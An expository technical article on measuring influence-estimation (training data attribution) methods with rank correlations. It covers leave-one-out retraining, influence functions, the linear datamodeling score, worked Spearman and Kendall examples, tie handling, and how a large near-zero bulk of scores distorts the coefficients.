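# Rank correlation as a measure for comparing influence-estimation methods against a reference ranking

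## Influence scores and the rankings they are compared with

Influence estimation, or training data attribution, is the branch of machine learning that studies how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behavior. Engineers use it to trace a model's mistakes back to bad data and to decide what to train on next. Calculating these contributions exactly takes too much computation for all but small models, so researchers have developed many approximations. To tell which approximations to trust, they usually obtain a limited number of true values by retraining. They then rank the same items by the true values and by the approximate ones, and compute a rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two rankings agree.

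### One query and four patients

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a logistic regression classifier to predict from 127 features whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The training set held about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang then deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. A classifier trained on the altered data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

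Koh and Liang picked one of those misclassified children as the query, which is a test input together with the output measured on it. The output here is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For every training patient, they estimated how the loss on the query would change if that patient were missing from the training set. This signed estimate is the patient's influence score. The four training children had scores 30 to 40 times the size of the next largest. Their importance was not apparent from the model's coefficients, since 14 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

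The child who had stayed out of hospital had a large positive score, which means that removing this child would raise the loss on the query. The three readmitted children had large negative scores, so removing any one of them would lower it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. Without the signs, the four children would look equally important, and nobody could tell from the scores which of them had pushed the model towards its mistake.

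### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

Koh and Liang's scores were estimates. To get the true value for one patient, one deletes that patient, trains the classifier again on everybody else and records the change in the query's loss. This is leave-one-out (LOO) retraining. For a training example z, a query q and a loss L:

LOO(z, q) = L(q; model trained without z) − L(q; model trained on all the data)

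Scoring a whole training set of n examples this way takes n + 1 trainings, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, or about 20,000 for the hospital data. This is practical for logistic regression but not for a large language model. With neural networks, two trainings on the same data also usually produce different models, because the training seed (the random choice of starting parameters and data order) differs. Retraining only once per example therefore mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of the seed.

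Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, avoid the retraining. Instead of deleting z, one imagines raising its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount ε. The parameters that minimise the training loss then shift, at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of ε. Multiplying this rate by the gradient of the query's loss gives the rate at which the loss on the query changes. Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, and the result is

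score(z, q) = (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Every term on the right comes from the one model that already exists.

The gradient ∇L(z) has one entry per model parameter, which gives how fast the loss on z changes as that parameter changes. An example that the model already fits well tends to have a small gradient, which brings its score closer to zero. Without H, the formula is a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The total is positive when parameter changes that improve the fit to z also improve the fit to q, and negative when they worsen the fit to q.

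The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. Its inverse magnifies the directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Moving the parameters in those directions barely raises the loss on the other training examples, so removing one example can change the parameters a lot.

The Hessian affects the sign of the scores as well as their size. When Koh and Liang left it out of the calculation for a classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the query's label came out as helpful and every image of the other digit as harmful. With the Hessian included, many images with the query's label were harmful. One was a 7 so different from the query, as measured through the model, that including it in training lowered the probability the model gave to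 the correct label.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks usually break these assumptions (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026), and the standard fixes move the formula away from the LOO effect. Authors also use different signs for influence. Koh and Liang defined it as the effect of adding weight to z, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues define it as the effect of removing z. Anyone who compares scores with retrained losses has to check the sign convention first, because a flipped sign turns a correlation of 0.4 into −0.4.

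Several popular methods drop the Hessian. They rely on a fact set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026): if the gradients of a training example and the query have a positive dot product, a training step on the example will lower the loss on the query. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (2024) describes Grad-Dot as the plain dot product of the two gradients at the final model. GradCos divides that product by the lengths of the gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) links this correction to outliers whose very large gradients inflate their scores. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up dot products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

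Other methods keep the curvature term in a form that takes fewer computing resources. K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate the Hessian by factorising it within each layer. TrackStar replaces it with a matrix computed from compressed gradients. TRAK and LoGRA store random projections of the gradients and compute the curvature in that smaller space. LoRIF (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected gradients further.

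### The 2017 comparison

To check the formula, Koh and Liang compared its predictions with the results of retraining. They trained logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, took one misclassified test image as the query, and selected the 500 training images with the largest scores in absolute value. They retrained the model without each of these images in turn and plotted the predicted change in the query's loss against the actual change. The two matched closely. They repeated the test on a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Over the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes, which measures how close the plotted points are to a straight line, was 0.86.

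Later evaluations also took one query and a set of removals, compared the predicted and retrained values for each removal, and summarized how well they agreed with a number, but they sometimes changed the details. Koh and Liang had tested only the images that their own method scored highest, so their plots contain no information about the tens of thousands of others. For the network, they had also restarted training from the finished parameters and run it for 30,000 steps, which takes less compute than training from scratch but can give a different answer.

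In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the same kind of test on a range of networks and often found much weaker agreement. For a small network trained on the Iris flower dataset, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when it did not. These are old results on very small models, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report a later argument that much of the apparent fragility came from using LOO retraining as the standard. The paper's choice of measure has held up better than these results. It reported Spearman's rank correlation alongside Pearson's and considered Spearman's often the better choice, because most interpretability methods aim to rank influential examples correctly by importance.

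### Why people want a ranking

Most users of influence scores act on the ranking the scores produce. Someone with thousands of training examples can read only a few hundred of them and needs to know which ones to read. Koh and Liang tested this use on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random tenth of 4,147 training emails, then had a simulated reviewer check the emails in order of each one's estimated influence on itself. The reviewer repaired the data with fewer checks this way than by starting with the emails of highest training loss or checking in random order.

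Data selection also tends to use the top of the ranking. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 methods that use influence to choose training data for language models, and 12 of them keep the top k items. Removal can start from either end. Li and colleagues, testing LoRIF on the language model GPT2-small, deleted the top-ranked 1% of 232,585 blocks of training text for each of ten queries. Perplexity on the queries, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, rose by 2.87 on average. Deleting the bottom-ranked 1% lowered it by 0.68. Removing blocks also reduced the number of training steps, which confounds both figures, but a useful signed ranking should produce changes in opposite directions, as this one did.

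Another reason to compare only the order of the scores is that their sizes are often unusable. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to unit length so that outliers do not dominate, and the resulting scores are no longer amounts of loss. Scores that keep their units can also be far off. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) predicted the effect of deleting groups of training examples from logistic regression models. The predictions tended to underestimate the true effects, with large errors in some cases, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

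Researchers judge an influence-estimation method against a reference ranking, which usually comes from retraining. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the exact ranking as a list of candidates sorted by true influence, and the estimated ranking as the same list sorted by estimated influence. Disagreement between the two counts as error only if both concern the same output, the same change to the data and the same way of updating the model. In their experiments with logistic regression, one extra training step on an example and a full re-optimisation after a tiny change in its weight produced almost unrelated rankings, although neither calculation involved a faulty approximation of its own target.

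### Two layouts

Researchers build the two columns of numbers in one of two ways. In a pointwise comparison, each row represents a single training example, as in Koh and Liang's plots. In a subset comparison, each row represents a model retrained on part of the data.

Influence-function scores for a query's loss are additive, so the predicted effect of deleting a group is the sum of its members' scores. Koh and colleagues used this property on 1,700 groups per dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and chose most of the groups to be coherent, for instance by clustering similar examples. The current form of this test draws the subsets at random. Its usual summary is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the Spearman correlation between summed scores and retrained outputs, averaged over queries. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) describe LDS as a standard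 metric for the field in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*.

| | Pointwise comparison | Subset comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One row | One training example | One random subset of the training data |
| Estimated value | The example's influence score | The sum of the scores of the examples in the subset |
| Reference value | Change in the query's loss after LOO retraining | Output on the query of a model retrained on the subset |
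| Correlation runs across | Training examples, for one query | Subsets, for one query |
| Average runs across | Queries | Queries |
| Retrainings per seed | One for each example tested, plus one on the full data | One for each subset |

An example has a positive score if removing it raises the loss, so a model trained on a subset with a high total score should have a low loss. If the output in the right-hand column is the loss, the sign of one of the two columns must be flipped for a high correlation to indicate success.

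The layouts also differ in how much evidence a given number of retrainings provides. In the pointwise layout, each retrained model gives evidence about only one example, and the change to be detected is tiny. Deng and colleagues note that on large datasets a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original. A model retrained on half the data differs much more, and its output reflects the presence or absence of every example, so tens to hundreds of models are typically enough for the score to stabilize. But this approach doesn't test each example's influence estimate separately, so a large error in one estimate can go unnoticed in a sum over thousands.

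Li and colleagues used both layouts to evaluate LoRIF. For the pointwise test, they fixed a training set of 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores, which avoids Koh and Liang's restriction to top-scoring examples. They trained one full model and 50 leave-one-out models for each of 50 seeds, 2,550 models in all. Averaged over 487 queries, the Spearman correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. The LDS, computed from models retrained on random halves of a much larger training set, also ranked LoRIF above LoGRA. An LDS of 0.40 would not mean the same as a pointwise correlation of 0.40, because the LDS measures how well a method's summed scores order models that are each missing half their data, while the pointwise correlation measures how well the method orders single deletions.

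## How rank correlations are computed and what they ignore

Both layouts produce two columns of numbers, the estimates and the reference values, and a coefficient measures how well they agree. This is usually Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ (rho) or Kendall's τ (tau). Pearson's r depends on the values themselves, while Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ depend only on their order.

### A worked example

This example uses six training points with made-up scores for one query, in thousandths of a unit of loss. The reference is the change in the query's loss after leave-one-out (LOO) retraining, and the estimate is the influence score. A positive number means removing the point raises the loss. The largest positive value gets rank 1.

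| Training point | Reference | Estimate | Reference rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | +6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | +5 | +7 | 2 | 1 |
| C | +1 | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −2 | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| E | −4 | −5 | 5 | 6 |
| F | −6 | −1 | 6 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation between estimates x and reference values y is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the column means, here 2 and 1. To get the numerator, subtract the means, multiply the two deviations for each point and add up the products, which gives 120. The squared deviations add up to 100 for the estimates and 220 for the reference. So r = 120/√22,000 = 0.81.

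Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied to the ranks. When neither column contains ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a point's two ranks and n is the number of points. Four of the six points are one place off, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

Kendall's τ counts pairs. A pair of points is concordant if both columns put the same member first, and discordant if they disagree. Six points make 15 pairs, and only A–B and E–F are discordant. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs, the original version of the coefficient, called tau-a, is

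τₐ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

which comes to (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Kendall's τ has a plain meaning: if someone picks two training points at random, it is the chance that the method orders them correctly minus the chance that it orders them wrongly.

The τ of 0.73 and the ρ of 0.89 describe the same two rankings, so a τ from one paper can't be compared with a ρ from another, and there is no fixed conversion between them. Because Spearman's formula squares the rank differences, a single badly misplaced point lowers ρ a lot. If a method put A last and the other five in the right order, ρ would fall to 0.14 and τ only to 0.33. A swap between first and second place lowers each coefficient as much as a swap between third and fourth, which is why top-weighted versions exist.

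### Tied scores

Some methods give many training examples the same score. *STRIDE* (2026), which estimates influence by sparse recovery, tracks the fraction of training examples that receive a score of exactly zero. These examples all tie in a pointwise comparison. Rounding the reference values can also produce ties.

Suppose the method in the worked example replaces every score with an absolute value of 3 or less with zero. C, D and F now tie for places 3, 4 and 5, so by convention each gets the average rank, 4. Pearson's formula applied to these ranks gives ρ = 0.76. The short formula incorrectly gives 0.77, because it is valid only when each column contains every rank from 1 to n once. The squared deviations from the mean rank add up to 17.5 for six distinct ranks, but only 15.5 for the tied column.

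The error is small here but grows with the number of ties. *Large-scale correlations between QSOs and IRAS galaxies*, an astronomy paper, works out the extreme case, in which every item in one column ties. The short formula then gives exactly 0.5, whatever the number of items. A method that gave every training example the same score would score higher than the 0.40 that LoRIF reached in the leave-one-out test. The full formula divides zero by zero in this case, so its result is undefined, which is correct because there is no ranking to evaluate. The paper recommends ranking tied items at random when ties are abundant, but using the full formula is enough to remove the spurious 0.5.

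Kendall's coefficient has two common versions for tied data. Tau-a leaves tied pairs out of the numerator but keeps them in the denominator. With C, D and F tied, there are 10 concordant pairs, 2 discordant pairs and 3 ties, so τₐ = 8/15 = 0.53. Tau-b shrinks the denominator to make up for the ties:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + T)(P + Q + U) )

T is the number of pairs tied only in the estimates, and U is the number tied only in the reference. Here τ_b = 8/√(15 · 12) = 0.60. If there are no ties, the two versions are equal.

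According to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024), tau-a is the average τ one would get by breaking ties at random, while tau-b is meant for measuring agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference. An evaluation of influence scores has a reference, and anyone working down a list with ties has to take the tied examples in some order, so tau-a is arguably the more natural choice. But SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, computes tau-b by default and does not offer tau-a, so evaluators who want tau-a have to compute it themselves.

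Breaking ties by position in the array is a more serious error. SciPy's ranking function averages tied ranks by default, but its "ordinal" option gives tied values distinct ranks in the order they occur. The table above happens to list the points in order of their reference values, so ordinal ranking would put C, D and F in the right order and raise ρ from 0.76 back to 0.89, even though the method itself did not order them.

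When both columns contain ties, breaking them by array order can make unrelated rankings appear to agree. Suppose there are 100 training points. The reference gives the first a positive value and the rest zero, while the method gives the last a positive score and the rest zero. The method misses the only point with a nonzero reference value, and ρ with averaged ranks is −0.01. With ordinal ranks it is 0.94, because the 98 points in between are tied at zero in both columns and keep the same array order in both. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* found a similar effect with a different coefficient. Breaking ties by document ID inflated the similarity between search engines' result lists, in which about a quarter of the documents were tied.

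Ties matter less in subset comparisons. In their analysis of the LDS, Vary and colleagues assume that ties have probability zero. This is reasonable when each predicted value is a sum over many scores and each reference value is a measured output of a retrained network.

### Errors that leave the coefficient unchanged

The definition that Vary and colleagues use for a randomly drawn pair of values X and Y makes it easy to see what Spearman's ρ leaves out:

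ρ = 12 · E[F_X(X) · F_Y(Y)] − 3

F_X(X) is the fraction of the estimates that are no larger than X, F_Y(Y) is the corresponding fraction for the reference values, and E is the average over all pairs of an estimate and its reference value. The formula depends on the estimates only through these fractions. Strictly increasing transformations of the estimates, such as multiplying them by ten or cubing them, do not change the fractions, so they do not change ρ. They do not change Kendall's τ either, because they preserve which of any two estimates is larger.

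The next table applies three such transformations to the estimates for the six points. Its last column gives R², the coefficient of determination, which compares the values directly:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

It is 1 when every estimate is exactly right, 0 when the estimates do only as well as guessing the reference mean every time, and negative when they do worse.

| Estimates | Spearman | Kendall | Pearson | R² |
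|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.81 | −44 |
| Increased by 10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.81 | −2.7 |
| Cubed | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.77 | −778 |

Adding 10 makes all six estimates positive, so every training point now appears helpful, including the three that are harmful. Someone who deleted all the points with negative scores would delete none. The rank correlations don't change, because they depend on the order of the estimates and not on their signs. The original estimates contain a smaller error of the same kind, since D has a score of +2 and a true effect of −2.

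Pearson's r is also unaffected by adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive one, so reporting it next to Spearman does not show whether the scores have the right size. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) criticizes the field's standard metrics for this and proposes R² for each prediction instead, split into direction, scale and bias. It tested influence scores on a related task, predicting how a model's outputs shift when the training targets change. On two classification datasets, the scale of the predictions was 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would be correct. No correlation coefficient could have detected this scale error, but one would still have shown that the scores were failing, because the direction was close to zero in these tests.

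### Why evaluators use Spearman anyway

Evaluators often want a measure that ignores magnitude. A method whose scores are all ten times too large is as good for finding the most important examples, the use Basu and colleagues had in mind, as one whose scores are exact. Methods that normalise gradients also aren't designed to estimate magnitude, so judging them by R² would be unfair.

Rank correlations are also less sensitive to extreme values. If A's reference value in the worked example were 120 instead of 12, Pearson's r would fall from 0.81 to 0.50, but Spearman's ρ would stay at 0.89 because the ranks would not change. An extreme value can also raise Pearson's r if the same point is extreme in the same direction in both columns. Basu and colleagues compared the two coefficients on the 40 most influential training images for one MNIST test image. For LeNet, a small convolutional network,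 Pearson was 0.83 and Spearman only 0.51. A gap like that can arise when a few large values match closely but the rest are poorly ordered. For VGG13, a deeper network, Spearman was higher, at 0.44 against 0.34.

Pearson's r is also lower when a method's scores rise with the true effects along a curve instead of a straight line. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics paper, gives an example in which one variable always increases with the other, so Spearman's ρ would be 1, but Pearson's r is only 0.78.

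Spearman's ρ also makes it easy to combine results across queries. Li and colleagues, who averaged ρ over queries in their test of LoRIF, point out that this works even if the scores for different queries are on different scales. If error were measured in units of loss, the queries with the largest losses would dominate the average.

These are good reasons to use Spearman when somebody will use the scores to choose which examples to read first. They don't apply to estimating how much worse a model would get without a certain data source, or to splitting a payment among the people who supplied the data, because both depend on the size of the effects.

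### Signed and absolute rankings

"Order of importance" can mean two things when scores have signs. A signed ranking runs from the most helpful example to the most harmful, with examples that have little effect in between. An absolute ranking ignores the signs and runs from the largest effect to the smallest, so helpful and harmful examples are mixed.

A method can do well on the signed ranking and badly on the ranking by absolute value. In the worked example, the signed ranking gives ρ = 0.89. By absolute value, the reference order is A, F, B, E, D, C and the estimated order is B, A, E, C, D, F. The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 0.26. Most of the drop comes from F, the most harmful point. F has the second-largest effect in the reference, but the method gives it a score of −1, the smallest in size. This moves F only one place in the signed ranking, because it is still near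 the harmful end, but moves it from second to sixth in the absolute ranking.

A method can also fail in the opposite way. If it returned the exact size of every effect but made every score positive, it would have an absolute ρ of 1 and a signed ρ of 0.20. It would help find the examples that matter, but would be nearly useless for deciding which of them to delete.

The signed ranking suits most debugging and data selection, where the user wants to remove harmful examples or keep helpful ones. An auditor looking for every example with a large effect on an output, in either direction, would use the absolute ranking. If a paper reports a Spearman correlation without specifying which ranking it used, readers can't tell which of these uses the method suits.

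### Group effects with the right order and the wrong size

In the group deletions that Koh and colleagues ran in 2019, influence scores ranked the effects of deletion well but were poor estimates of their magnitudes. Rank correlations were 0.89 to 0.99 across three outputs: the prediction on a test example, the loss on that example, and the loss on the deleted examples themselves. The scores usually had the right sign but were too small except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

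Koh and colleagues also tried natural groups. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, they treated each worker's examples as a group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on the total test loss was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. When they removed all 35,000 examples by the most prolific worker and retrained the model, its overall test performance got worse.

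The scores are too small because an influence function uses the curvature of the loss on the full training set. The deleted examples contributed to that curvature. Without them the loss is flatter in some directions, and the parameters move further than the formula predicts. For k identical copies of one example, and with the model's raw prediction on a test example as the output, Koh and colleagues derived a close approximation of the true effect:

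effect ≈ influence / (1 − k·c)

The number c is large when few other training examples point in the same direction as the deleted ones, so the remaining examples do little to constrain the parameters.

The ranking is preserved if the correction factor in this formula, 1/(1 − k·c), is about the same for every group, because all the effects are then underestimated by the same proportion. If the factor varies, the order can change. Suppose two groups have estimated influences of 10 and 8, and correction factors of 1.2 and 2. Their true effects are then about 12 and 16, so the estimated ranking is wrong. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the factor varied so much that the correlation broke down, and others in which some predicted effects had the wrong sign. They could not explain why the predictions were so much better on real datasets than their theory guaranteed. The high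 correlations are therefore an observation about certain datasets and linear classifiers, and there is no general rule that estimates of the wrong size still give the right order.

Later work mostly corrected the sizes of the predicted effects. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) repeated this kind of test with logistic regression on five datasets of images, text and audio, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Ordinary influence functions again tended to underestimate the effects. They then multiplied each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how strongly the fitted model depends on that one example. The corrected predictions were close to the true values in nearly every case. The correction matters most when the model has little regularization and many parameters relative to the number of examples.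 If h were the same for every example, the correction would multiply all the scores by one constant, and Spearman's ρ would not improve even though the predictions had gone from clearly too small to roughly right.

### Two networks with the same correlation

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that Spearman's coefficient is part of the reason influence functions look unreliable. They repeated the Iris experiments of Basu and colleagues 50 times and found no significant effect of network depth or width on the correlation, whereas Basu and colleagues had found that it fell as networks grew. They then compared two small networks, one with a single hidden layer of five units, trained on Iris with weight decay, and the other with 128 units, trained on MNIST. For each, they plotted the estimated and true loss changes for 40 training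 examples. The two sets of values matched closely on Iris, apart from a difference in scale, but were far apart on MNIST. Both networks nevertheless had an "absolute Spearman correlation" of about 0.85.

Epifano and colleagues blamed non-monotonic relations, in which the true effects do not consistently rise or consistently fall as the estimated ones rise, and concluded that these can make Spearman's coefficient misleading. The coefficient measures monotonicity. According to SciPy's documentation, a value of +1 or −1 implies an exactly monotonic relation, and departures from monotonicity pull the coefficient towards zero. Non-monotonicity can explain why both networks scored 0.85 and not 1, but it can't by itself explain why a network with good magnitudes and one with bad magnitudes got the same score.

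A simpler explanation is that ranks contain no magnitudes. In the worked example, cubing the estimates preserves their order, so ρ stays at 0.89, but R² falls from 0.61 to −778. Estimates can even have a ρ of 1 and very wrong magnitudes, as the cubes of the reference values would. Because ρ ignores magnitude, the results for the two networks are to be expected and need no further explanation.

The diagnosis may have come from confusing signed and absolute rankings. Epifano and colleagues ordered the examples by estimated loss change and expected the true changes to shrink towards zero along the ranking, as they would in a good absolute ranking. Even in a perfect signed ranking, the effects go from large and positive through zero to large and negative, so their sizes fall and then rise. In the worked example, the sizes in reference order are 12, 5, 1, 2, 4 and 6. The phrase "absolute Spearman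 correlation" is also ambiguous. It could mean a correlation between absolute values or a signed correlation with its minus sign removed. The second would hide a completely reversed ranking.

The two values of 0.85 are not quite comparable because the 40 examples were selected differently. The Iris examples were the training examples with the highest loss, while the MNIST examples were those with the largest absolute estimated influence. Selecting by absolute influence removes examples with scores near zero and can leave one group of strongly positive scores and another of strongly negative ones. If each group had 20 members, a method that got every sign right but ordered the examples at random within each group would still have an average signed ρ of 0.75. A correlation of 0.85 on such a selection may therefore reflect little more than correct signs. Computing ρ separately within each group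 would show how well the method ordered examples with the same sign.

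## What happens when most scores are near zero

In a large training set, removing one example often changes the loss on a query less than changing the training seed does, so the order of such examples in the reference ranking is mostly random. These examples are the bulk, and the bulk share, b, is the fraction of the training set they make up. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ treat a misplaced example in the bulk the same way as a misplaced influential one, so if b is close to 1, the bulk determines nearly the whole coefficient.

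### The cost of an unordered bulk

The calculations below are illustrations for a very large training set. Suppose a method puts every example outside the bulk in its correct position. Suppose also that the bulk forms one unbroken block in both rankings, and that the reference's order within the block is random and therefore unrelated to the method's. The block lies partway through a signed ranking and at the end of an absolute one, but the results are the same either way.

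If ranks are written as fractions of n, so that they run from 0 to 1, Spearman's formula becomes

ρ = 1 − 6 · E[d²]

where d is the difference between an example's two ranks and E is the average over all examples. Outside the bulk, d is zero. An example in the bulk has two unrelated ranks on a stretch of length b, and the average squared distance between two random points on such a stretch is b²/6. A share b of the examples contributes this amount, so E[d²] = b³/6 and

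ρ = 1 − b³

For Kendall's τ, two examples picked at random both belong to the bulk with probability b². Such a pair is as likely to be discordant as concordant, so it adds nothing on average. All other pairs are concordant, which gives

τ = 1 − b²

A bulk share of b = 0.50 lowers ρ only to 0.875. At b = 0.90, ρ is 0.271 and τ is 0.190. At b = 0.99, ρ is 0.030 and τ is 0.020, so a method that perfectly sorted the most important 1% of the training set would get almost the same correlations as one that assigned scores at random.

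A method may also get the bulk partly right. If the Spearman correlation inside the bulk is r, the overall value is

ρ = 1 − b³(1 − r)

With b = 0.99 and r = 0.40, ρ is 0.42, and almost all of it comes from the order of examples that hardly affect the query. If the important examples all lie at the top of the ranking, shuffling them at random among themselves lowers ρ by only (1 − b)³, which is one millionth at b = 0.99.

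### Getting the important examples wrong

Now suppose the opposite. A method orders the bulk exactly as the reference does, but puts the important examples, which the reference has at the top, at the bottom. Each important example moves by b, and each example in the bulk moves up by 1 − b to fill the gap. The average squared difference is (1 − b)·b² + b·(1 − b)², which simplifies to b(1 − b), so

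ρ = 1 − 6b(1 − b)

At b = 0.99 the rank correlation is 0.94, yet the first 1% of this list contains none of the examples that matter. A method that kept the bulk in order but swapped the most helpful 0.5% with the most harmful 0.5% would also get 0.94.

No real method is likely to get this result, because the reference order of the bulk depends mostly on the training seed, and a method can't predict how the seed will order examples whose true effects are nearly equal. If the order of the bulk is random, the same mistake gives ρ = 1 − b³ − 6b(1 − b), or −0.03 at b = 0.99.

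The calculation still shows that the important examples carry little weight in ρ. Moving the top 1% from the correct end of the ranking to the wrong end lowers ρ by 6b(1 − b), about 0.06, whether or not the method orders the bulk well. For a single query with 50 retrained examples, the standard error of ρ between unrelated rankings is about 0.14, so a difference of 0.06 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

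| Important examples | Bulk | ρ at b = 0.90 | ρ at b = 0.99 | τ at b = 0.90 | τ at b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | Random order | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Perfect order | All tied in the estimates | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.44 (tau-b) | 0.14 (tau-b) |
| Wrong end | Perfect order | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Wrong end | Random order | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.02 |

### Ties in sparse scores

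The second row of the table describes a sparse method, which gives the whole bulk one score, usually zero. Every example in the bulk then has the average rank of the block. The covariance between the two columns of ranks is (1 − b³)/12, the same as before, because the random order inside the block had contributed nothing to it on average. But the variance of the method's ranks falls from 1/12 to (1 − b³)/12, since they no longer spread out over the block. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

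ρ = ((1 − b³)/12) / √( (1/12) · (1 − b³)/12 ) = √(1 − b³)

At b = 0.99, ρ rises from 0.03 to 0.17, although the method has found no more influential examples. Somebody could set the 99% of an ordinary method's scores that are nearest to zero to exactly zero and report a correlation almost six times as high. Tau-b also rises, to √(1 − b²). Tau-a stays at 0.02, and breaking the ties at random brings ρ back to 0.03 on average.

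The higher value is defensible, because a tie means that the method has no information about the order, which is more accurate than an arbitrary ranking of a million negligible scores. But a comparison between a sparse method and a dense one then has to treat both the same way, for example by setting the same fraction of scores to zero.

Ties also limit how high ρ can go. If the reference has no ties, a method that gives a share b of its items the same score can reach at most √(1 − b³), even if the reference orders the bulk meaningfully. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives similar limits for counts with many zeros, and *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) argues that the coefficient alone can't show how strong an association is, because its attainable range is narrower than −1 to 1.

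The lower limit of ρ can be close to zero. Suppose that 99% of the values in each column are zero and the rest are positive. A method that gives all its positive scores to the wrong examples gets ρ = −0.01, the lowest possible value. A reader who expects total failure to produce −1 would mistake this for no relation.

The estimators in this literature include a separate Spearman correlation for cases where both values are positive. Applied to influence scores, this correlation would measure how well a sparse method orders the examples it has found, but it would leave out every influential example that the method scored as zero.

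*STRIDE* reports that, for language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the median query had non-zero scores for only 53 to 56 of more than a million pre-training examples. With 54 non-zero scores in a million, ρ across the whole training set could not exceed 0.013. A random sample of 50 examples would miss all 54 in 99.7% of draws, and in those draws ρ would be undefined because every estimate would be zero. In fine-tuning, only 60% to 68% of the scores were zero, so the upper limit on ρ is between 0.83 and 0.89.

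### How large the bulk is

*STRIDE*'s zeros are poor evidence of how many examples truly have near-zero influence, because the method produces them by design. In its largest setting, it fits scores for about 11.4 million examples to the responses of 1,000 subsets. Infinitely many sets of scores would fit, and a penalty on the total size of the scores selects a solution in which most are zero. *STRIDE* also reports that influence is concentrated on a few examples in MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, but it measures this on scores recovered in the same way.

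Methods without such a penalty also give concentrated scores, though much less so. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated influence for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, scanning millions of training sequences per query. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For most queries, the largest scores followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. For three queries, the fitted distribution had no finite standard deviation.

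The same paper warns that its percentages may understate the concentration because they leave out negative scores. If many sequences raise or lower the model's output more or less at random, their effects largely cancel. Counting only the increases makes these effects look like a large amount of real influence, so the top sequences' share looks smaller than it is.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found a flatter distribution for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The top 5% of 5 million documents accounted for about 20% of the positive influence, with the same caveat about cancellation. Among the top 500 documents, scores fell with rank as a power law, with an average exponent between −0.32 and −0.38. With an exponent of −0.36, the 100th document has 19% of the influence of the first, and the 500th has 11%. No sudden drop separates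 the important documents from the bulk, so where the bulk begins depends on how small a difference the reference can detect.

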